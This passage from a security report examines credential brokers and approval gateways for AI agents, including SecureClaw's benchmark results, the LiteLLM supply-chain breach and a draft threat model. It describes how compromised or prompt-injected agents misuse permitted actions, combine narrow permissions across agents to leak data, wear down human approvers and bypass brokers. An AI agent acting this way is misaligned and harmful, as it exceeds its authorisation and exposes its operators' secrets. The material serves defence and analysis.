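A prototype broker by He and Yu works with AWS and Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Over 5,000 trials, it added a median of 28.2 ms to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 ms to an AWS firewall change. Looking up the firewall's current state took 85.3 ms of the AWS delay. They also tried nine kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker blocked every unauthorised change. The cases targeted the rules the broker was built to enforce, so they mainly test whether its code works as designed.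 A revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to take effect, because the broker refreshes its revocation number every five seconds.

The strictest drift setting refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, because it treats even an edited description as a change. The broker can't make its check part of AWS's transaction, so another program could change the firewall just after the check. AWS may also give the broker slightly outdated information.

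Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, bind an approval to a code computed from the whole request. Suppose an agent wants to email an invoice to a manager. A gateway outside the agent adds the caller, the session and other context, and writes the fields in a fixed form. It then uses a secret key k to compute:

h = HMAC(k, request)

A policy engine approves h, a value computed from the proposed email's details, including its recipient. The executor, the only component that can send the email, recomputes h and checks that the approval is recent and unused. If a compromised agent changes the recipient after approval, h no longer matches and the executor does not send the email. The agent also receives only a reference number and a short summary of the invoice, so it can't pass on the full text.

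Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 4 of 629 cases (0.64%), compared with 31.48% without a defence. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 91.65% to zero across 2,000 cases. In a separate test, the executor refused all 25 forged, altered or replayed requests and accepted the four legitimate ones. SecureClaw also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed, from 70.1% to 60.8%.

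The four attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo all used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the agent took a permitted kind of action that involved the wrong person or lacked necessary context. In the fourth, it made a permitted change to the wrong object. More detailed policies might have stopped these attacks, but Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action a policy allows is what the user wanted.

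### Who judges the purpose

These designs can ensure that the agent does exactly what someone approved, but not that the approval was sensible. He and Yu acknowledge that their broker will execute a harmful proposal if the admission service certifies it. If the developer approves the stranger's patch, the merge can meet all five conditions in Santos-Grueiro's scheme.

An outside guard can't judge the purpose of an action, even with more detailed policies, so a person or a model still has to, and either can be fooled. That judgement matters less when the action is reversible and someone independent reviews it before it takes effect. A classifier that misses 17% of bad actions may be acceptable for pushes to a working branch, but not for deletions from a production database.

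The reply works well for most coding, because git keeps earlier versions and customers don't run code from an unmerged branch. But a push may start a workflow with access to secrets before anyone reviews the change. Other actions can't be undone at all, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. An operator can restart a virtual machine, but its users will already have had an outage.

The reviewer also has to be independent. A second model that reads the same issue comments may be misled by the same text, and the developer who assigned the task may be too ready to accept a working fix. The approval should cover only the version that the reviewer read, and GitHub can dismiss approvals automatically when someone pushes new code. Even then, a reviewer may miss a well-hidden back door, and none of these studies measures how often that happens.

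A coding agent can reasonably be allowed to push to its own branch without asking and run tests there without secrets, as long as a second person must approve the merge. Someone would then have to review the stranger's patch as a small change to a login page, which is a better use of human attention than answering the fiftieth permission prompt of the day. Shutting down a production machine takes effect without a similar stage for review. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its own experiment suggests that they will do this better if such requests are rare.

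## The broker as a target and a point of failure

The coding agent gets a token for one repository, but the broker that supplies it holds the GitHub App's private key, which can be used to get tokens for all 200 repositories. The broker may also hold other teams' keys. The most serious objection to credential brokers is that they gather secrets that used to be scattered over many machines, so one break-in can expose them all.

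Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 developers keep credentials on their laptops, and each laptop has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year. The company can expect to lose five developers' credentials a year. Moving them all to a broker with a 1% annual chance of compromise cuts the expected loss to one developer's credentials a year, but there is now a 1% chance of losing all 100 sets at once. If thefts from laptops were independent, losing all 100 sets in the same year would practically never happen. Thefts aren't independent in practice, because many machines install the same packages.

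### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's programs and model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It holds the API keys for these providers so that each program doesn't need its own, which makes it a kind of credential broker. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. A group called TeamPCP had stolen an Aqua token in February. According to Pluto Security's *TeamPCP/ UNC6780* (2026), Aqua tried to replace the token on 1 March, but the attackers kept their access and turned Trivy into a credential stealer on 19 March.

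*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes what made the company's pipeline vulnerable. All its steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The pipeline also didn't pin the Trivy scanner to a known version, so it ran the malicious one, which could read the publishing credentials even though the scanner didn't need them.

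Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers took the publishing credentials from that environment, but Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, relays a finding by the security company ReversingLabs that they got in through Dholakia's personal GitHub account. Either way, the attackers uploaded the packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

The first malicious version carried its code in the gateway's server program. The second added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that never use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain LiteLLM doesn't own. The engineer Callum McMahon found the code after a bug made it start new Python processes, each of which ran it again, until they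 used up a computer's resources.

The maintainers say the packages were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI runs the index, and because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. Someone who installed LiteLLM at noon that day, about 80 minutes after the first upload, could wrongly conclude from the shorter figure that they were safe. The maintainers' advice is safer than their estimate, since they tell everyone who installed an unpinned version before 16:00 UTC to check.

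### How much the attackers took

Hartman's CB4A draft, in a paragraph about LiteLLM, states that the campaign took over 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Pluto Security labels both numbers "self-reported" and applies them to the whole TeamPCP campaign, in which it counts 37 incidents. Its figure of 500,000 is for credentials rather than identities, and one identity can have many credentials. Sources told BleepingComputer, in a story that Fixed Intel reposted, that there were about 500,000 "data exfils", many of them duplicates, but BleepingComputer couldn't confirm this.

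The security company Hudson Rock later obtained a 153 GB archive of the stolen data. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the archive contains 433,909 files, and that Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Hudson Rock sells threat intelligence, so it has a reason to make the breach look large, and CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2488 firms* (2026) calls the data "allegedly stolen". Still, the counts come from files that somebody has examined. They suggest that a few thousand organisations lost secrets, and they don't support a figure of 500,000 identities.

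Hartman cites the incident as an example of the danger of keeping many long-lived credentials in one process. That description fits LiteLLM's pipeline, which held publishing credentials, and any gateway that ran a malicious package. But the gateway's official container image pinned its dependencies, and LiteLLM says customers who ran that image were safe. The records Hudson Rock could attribute came from build machines, where companies had left secrets in environment variables. Much of the damage therefore came from scattered secrets, which a single malicious package could collect from thousands of places on the same day.

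A broker's own software could be compromised in the same way as in this incident, and a malicious update would run beside the secrets. PyPI recommends lock files, which record a hash of each approved package, and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Either measure would probably have kept out LiteLLM's malicious versions. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the delay.

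### Separating decisions from credentials

Hartman addresses the concentration of secrets by separating the policy component, which can't reach any credentials, from the delivery component, which must not act without a signed approval.

An attacker who takes over only the policy component can approve any request but can't read the vault. The attacker still needs an agent to collect the tokens, and already has one if the attack began with a compromised agent. That agent could request write access to all 200 repositories, and the delivery component would mint the tokens. But the attacker wouldn't get the app's private key, and the log would record each token issued.

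According to Hartman, requests that need a person's approval would still need it, but this is true only if the delivery component checks the person's signature itself. In the draft's flow, the delivery component relies on the policy component's signature, so a compromised policy component could label a dangerous request as low-risk.

Taking over the delivery component is worse, because it has access to the vault. An attacker who controls the component could ignore the approval rule and request every credential that the vault will release to it. Splitting off the policy component doesn't prevent this, because the attacker no longer needs an approval. Hartman describes the remaining risk as the brief period when a credential is in the component's memory, which is a fair description if the attacker can only read memory.

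The vault therefore has to impose limits of its own. Hartman suggests a hardware security module, which can use a key without releasing it. If the GitHub App's key is kept in one, an attacker can have the module sign requests for tokens but can't copy the key, so has to stop once the company regains control. A company could also run a separate delivery component for each team, with access only to that team's secrets.

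An attacker who controls both components gains few extra credentials but can attach a valid approval to each theft, so that it looks like ordinary work in the log.

Keeping secrets away from the policy component helps most against attacks that start with a malicious request, because that component has to read forms that agents fill in. The benefit is smaller on a single laptop. Hartman claims the same security properties at every scale, but the smallest version merges the delivery component with vault access and runs everything on one machine. Anyone with administrator rights on that machine can probably reach all of it.

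### The draft's threat model

The draft's abstract counts ten threats, but its appendix lists eleven.

| Threat | Hartman's main defence | Remaining risk, according to Hartman |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the delivery component | Hardened process that wipes credentials after use | Credentials in memory during minting |
| Slow revocation | Very short lifetimes | Services that cache their decisions |
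| Stolen tokens | Tokens bound to a private key | Theft of the token and key together |
| Evaded or tired approvers | Rate limits and test requests | Human error |
| Persuasive reasons from the agent | Policy ignores the reason | None, if built as specified |
| Several agents combining narrow permissions | Monitoring across agents | New deployments with no history to compare |
| Tampering with the log | Separate storage and linked hashes | Takeover of the broker and log together |
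| Malicious values in a request form | Strict data types, compiled policies | Low, if built correctly |
| Pressure to bypass a failed broker | Refusal by default, plus an emergency procedure | Poor governance |
| Impersonation of an approver | Hardware login keys and signed responses | Theft of the approver's key |
| Agents that avoid the broker | Network rules | Machines with weak network separation |

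Narrow scopes alone can't stop an attacker from combining the permissions of several agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can publish web pages, but neither can do both. An attacker who controls both agents can pass the records through a shared folder and publish them. Each request to the broker looks normal, so somebody has to compare the agents' activity to detect the leak.

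To keep approvers alert, Hartman suggests imposing breaks after a run of approvals and occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious. Breaks seem sensible because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The test requests may work too, but they give people more prompts to read.

If an administrator writes an overly broad policy, the broker will grant too much access even when it works as designed. This may well be more common than a break-in, but it is not one of the eleven threats.

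### What the log can show

The draft requires a log entry whenever the broker receives a request, makes a decision, or issues or revokes a credential. Neither component may change existing entries. A hash chain makes changes detectable. If H is a hash function and eᵢ is the i-th entry, the log stores:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Altering the fifth entry changes h₅ and every hash after it. An attacker who controls the log could recompute them, so somebody has to keep copies of recent hashes in another system.

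The chain protects only entries that have been written, so a compromised delivery component can take a credential from the vault without logging it. Hartman therefore recommends comparing the broker's log with the services' logs. If GitHub records a push by the company's app and the broker's log has no matching entry, someone used a credential outside the broker.

Actual products log less than this. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* describes a broker that runs on a developer's computer and keeps no record of individual requests unless the developer names a log file. Even then, it omits requests that it forwarded without adding a credential, unless the developer also turns on more detailed logging. An upload to an attacker's server would normally be one of those requests. According to Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals*, the setup for the agent harness Hermes creates a file called `audit.log`,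 but the proxy version Hermes uses writes its records to another file, so `audit.log` stays empty.

### When part of the broker is down

A broker fails closed if it refuses requests when it can't check them, and fails open if it lets them through. Hartman's broker issues no credentials if the policy component, the delivery component, the vault or the log is unavailable. If only the approval service is down, low-risk requests continue and the rest fail. If the identity service is down, agents that already have an identity can keep using it until it expires.

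Requiring all four components makes outages more common. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available about 99.6% of the time, which means roughly 35 hours of outage a year, compared with just under nine for one component. A longer TTL can delay the effect on an agent, because a minted token keeps working until it expires. An agent with an hour left on its token can often finish its task, while one with a five-minute token soon has to stop.

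When the broker fails closed, the coding agent's pull request is usually late. Failing closed is a harder problem for an agent that repairs production systems, because the fault that stops the broker may be the one the agent has to fix. Engineers under pressure may then copy a long-lived key into the agent's environment, where it stays after the repair because nobody documented it.

Hartman tries to prevent this with an official emergency procedure that two people must authorise together. It skips the policy component but still writes to the log, expires after 30 minutes by default, and requires a review afterwards. These are good limits, but the procedure only replaces the policy component. If the vault or the delivery component is down, it still can't issue a credential, and if the log is down, it can't meet its own logging rule. A company needs spare copies of those parts and two authorised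 people it can reach at night, or someone will improvise a workaround.

Hermes fails closed if it can't get its secrets from the Bitwarden password manager, because the proxy won't start. An operator can let it fall back to keys in the host's environment, but those may be out of date. If Infisical's proxy can't supply a credential, it forwards the request without one. The service will normally reject the request, but any data in it has already left the machine.

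### On the developer's machine or elsewhere

Infisical's local broker uses one command to launch a proxy that injects credentials, and then the agent. Both run on the same computer, so an operating-system sandbox has to keep them apart. The sandbox blocks the agent's access to the proxy's files, the developer's keychain, ssh-agent, and folders such as `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`. It also removes environment variables whose names suggest they hold secrets.

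On macOS and most Linux machines, the agent can reach the network only through the proxy. If a Linux machine can't give the agent a private network, Infisical shows a warning and lets the agent share the host's network, where a program can connect directly instead of using the proxy. If the Linux sandbox can't start at all, Infisical refuses to run the agent. Infisical has no sandbox for Windows, so developers there have to turn the protection off explicitly.

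Even where the proxy is the only route out, it forwards requests to unknown hosts unless the developer sets `--unmatched-host=block`. The agent can also read most other files, including any file of passwords inside the project.

The local proxy uses the developer's own login. Infisical argues that a permission boundary between developers and themselves "would be theater". That is reasonable for secrets the developer can already read, but the proxy then doesn't narrow the access those secrets grant. If a secret is a GitHub token for 200 repositories, the proxy will use it for requests to any of them.

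A local broker exposes one developer's secrets if it fails. Code that escapes the agent's sandbox can probably reach the broker's memory or the developer's login. A remote broker is out of that code's reach, but it holds many people's secrets, and an outage stops all their agents. If another company runs the broker, customers also depend on that company to keep each customer's secrets separate, and regulations may limit where it can store them.

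A company can combine a remote broker with a local proxy. The broker keeps the GitHub App's key and issues a token limited to `web-shop`, and the proxy on the developer's machine adds that token to outgoing requests. An attacker who breaks into the laptop can then get that token and whatever the developer's login can request from the broker.

### Running costs

There are few published measurements of the delay a broker adds. Hartman's draft sets a design target of less than 10 ms for an automatic approval. The prototype by He and Yu, which also checks the state of the system, took longer than that but typically added well under a second. A distant broker also adds a network round trip for each new token.

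Infisical sets six environment variables so that common tools accept its proxy's certificate, but GitHub's command-line tool and most other tools written in Go use the operating system's list of trusted issuers instead. On macOS, Infisical therefore adds its own certificate authority to the developer's login keychain. The authority's private key then stays on disk, where malware outside the sandbox could steal it, although Infisical's documentation elsewhere lists the key among the things "never written anywhere".

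Infisical's proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so Git has to use HTTPS instead of SSH, and an agent in the sandbox can't reach a test database on the developer's machine. Some tools also fail to start because their configuration is in a blocked folder. Infisical suggests pointing GitHub's tool at an empty folder rather than unblocking its configuration file, which contains the real token.

Someone also has to maintain the broker's rules. In Hermes, each new service needs an entry listing its hosts and the header that carries its key, and header names vary by provider. Two variables that contain the same key have to share a rule, because separate rules for one host would reject each other's requests. Hermes supports Docker containers, and Nous Research estimates that connecting another kind of sandbox would take about 150 lines of code.

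Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, warns that a bug in a broker can leak a key, inject the wrong one or make the broker fail open. Bhinder used Claude Opus 4.8 to connect an open-source broker to HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store for secrets, and had other agents review the result. The reviewing agents found that the broker never checked one of its tokens at startup, so a bad token would have failed silently later. They also found an error that would have stopped the broker from starting.

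### Fewer credentials, or none

Some credentials don't need a broker because the program shouldn't have them at all. LiteLLM's scanner didn't need publishing credentials, and Dholakia and Jaff have since begun running tests, scans and publishing in separate environments.

LiteLLM has also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces the stored publishing token with short-lived ones for an approved build workflow. This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but attackers can still publish if the approval is too broad. Pluto Security describes an attack in June on a similar system at npm, which checked the workflow file's name but not its branch. The attackers used temporary branches to publish malicious versions of 32 packages.

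The coding agent's commands also don't need most of its credentials, including the staging key and the model key, so the developer can keep those two keys out of the microVM without a broker.

Even the GitHub token may be unnecessary inside the task. The harness could download the issue and the code beforehand, and a small program on the host could push the agent's patch to `fix-login` afterwards. That program would need a token, but it would take no requests from the sandbox, so the developer wouldn't have to maintain an intercepting proxy. It should apply the patch to a clean copy of the repository, because git can run commands named in a repository's own configuration. But the agent couldn't fetch a second repository or read GitHub's test results while it worked.

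A broker is more useful for an agent that moves between several services in an unpredictable order, especially if some of those services issue only long-lived keys.
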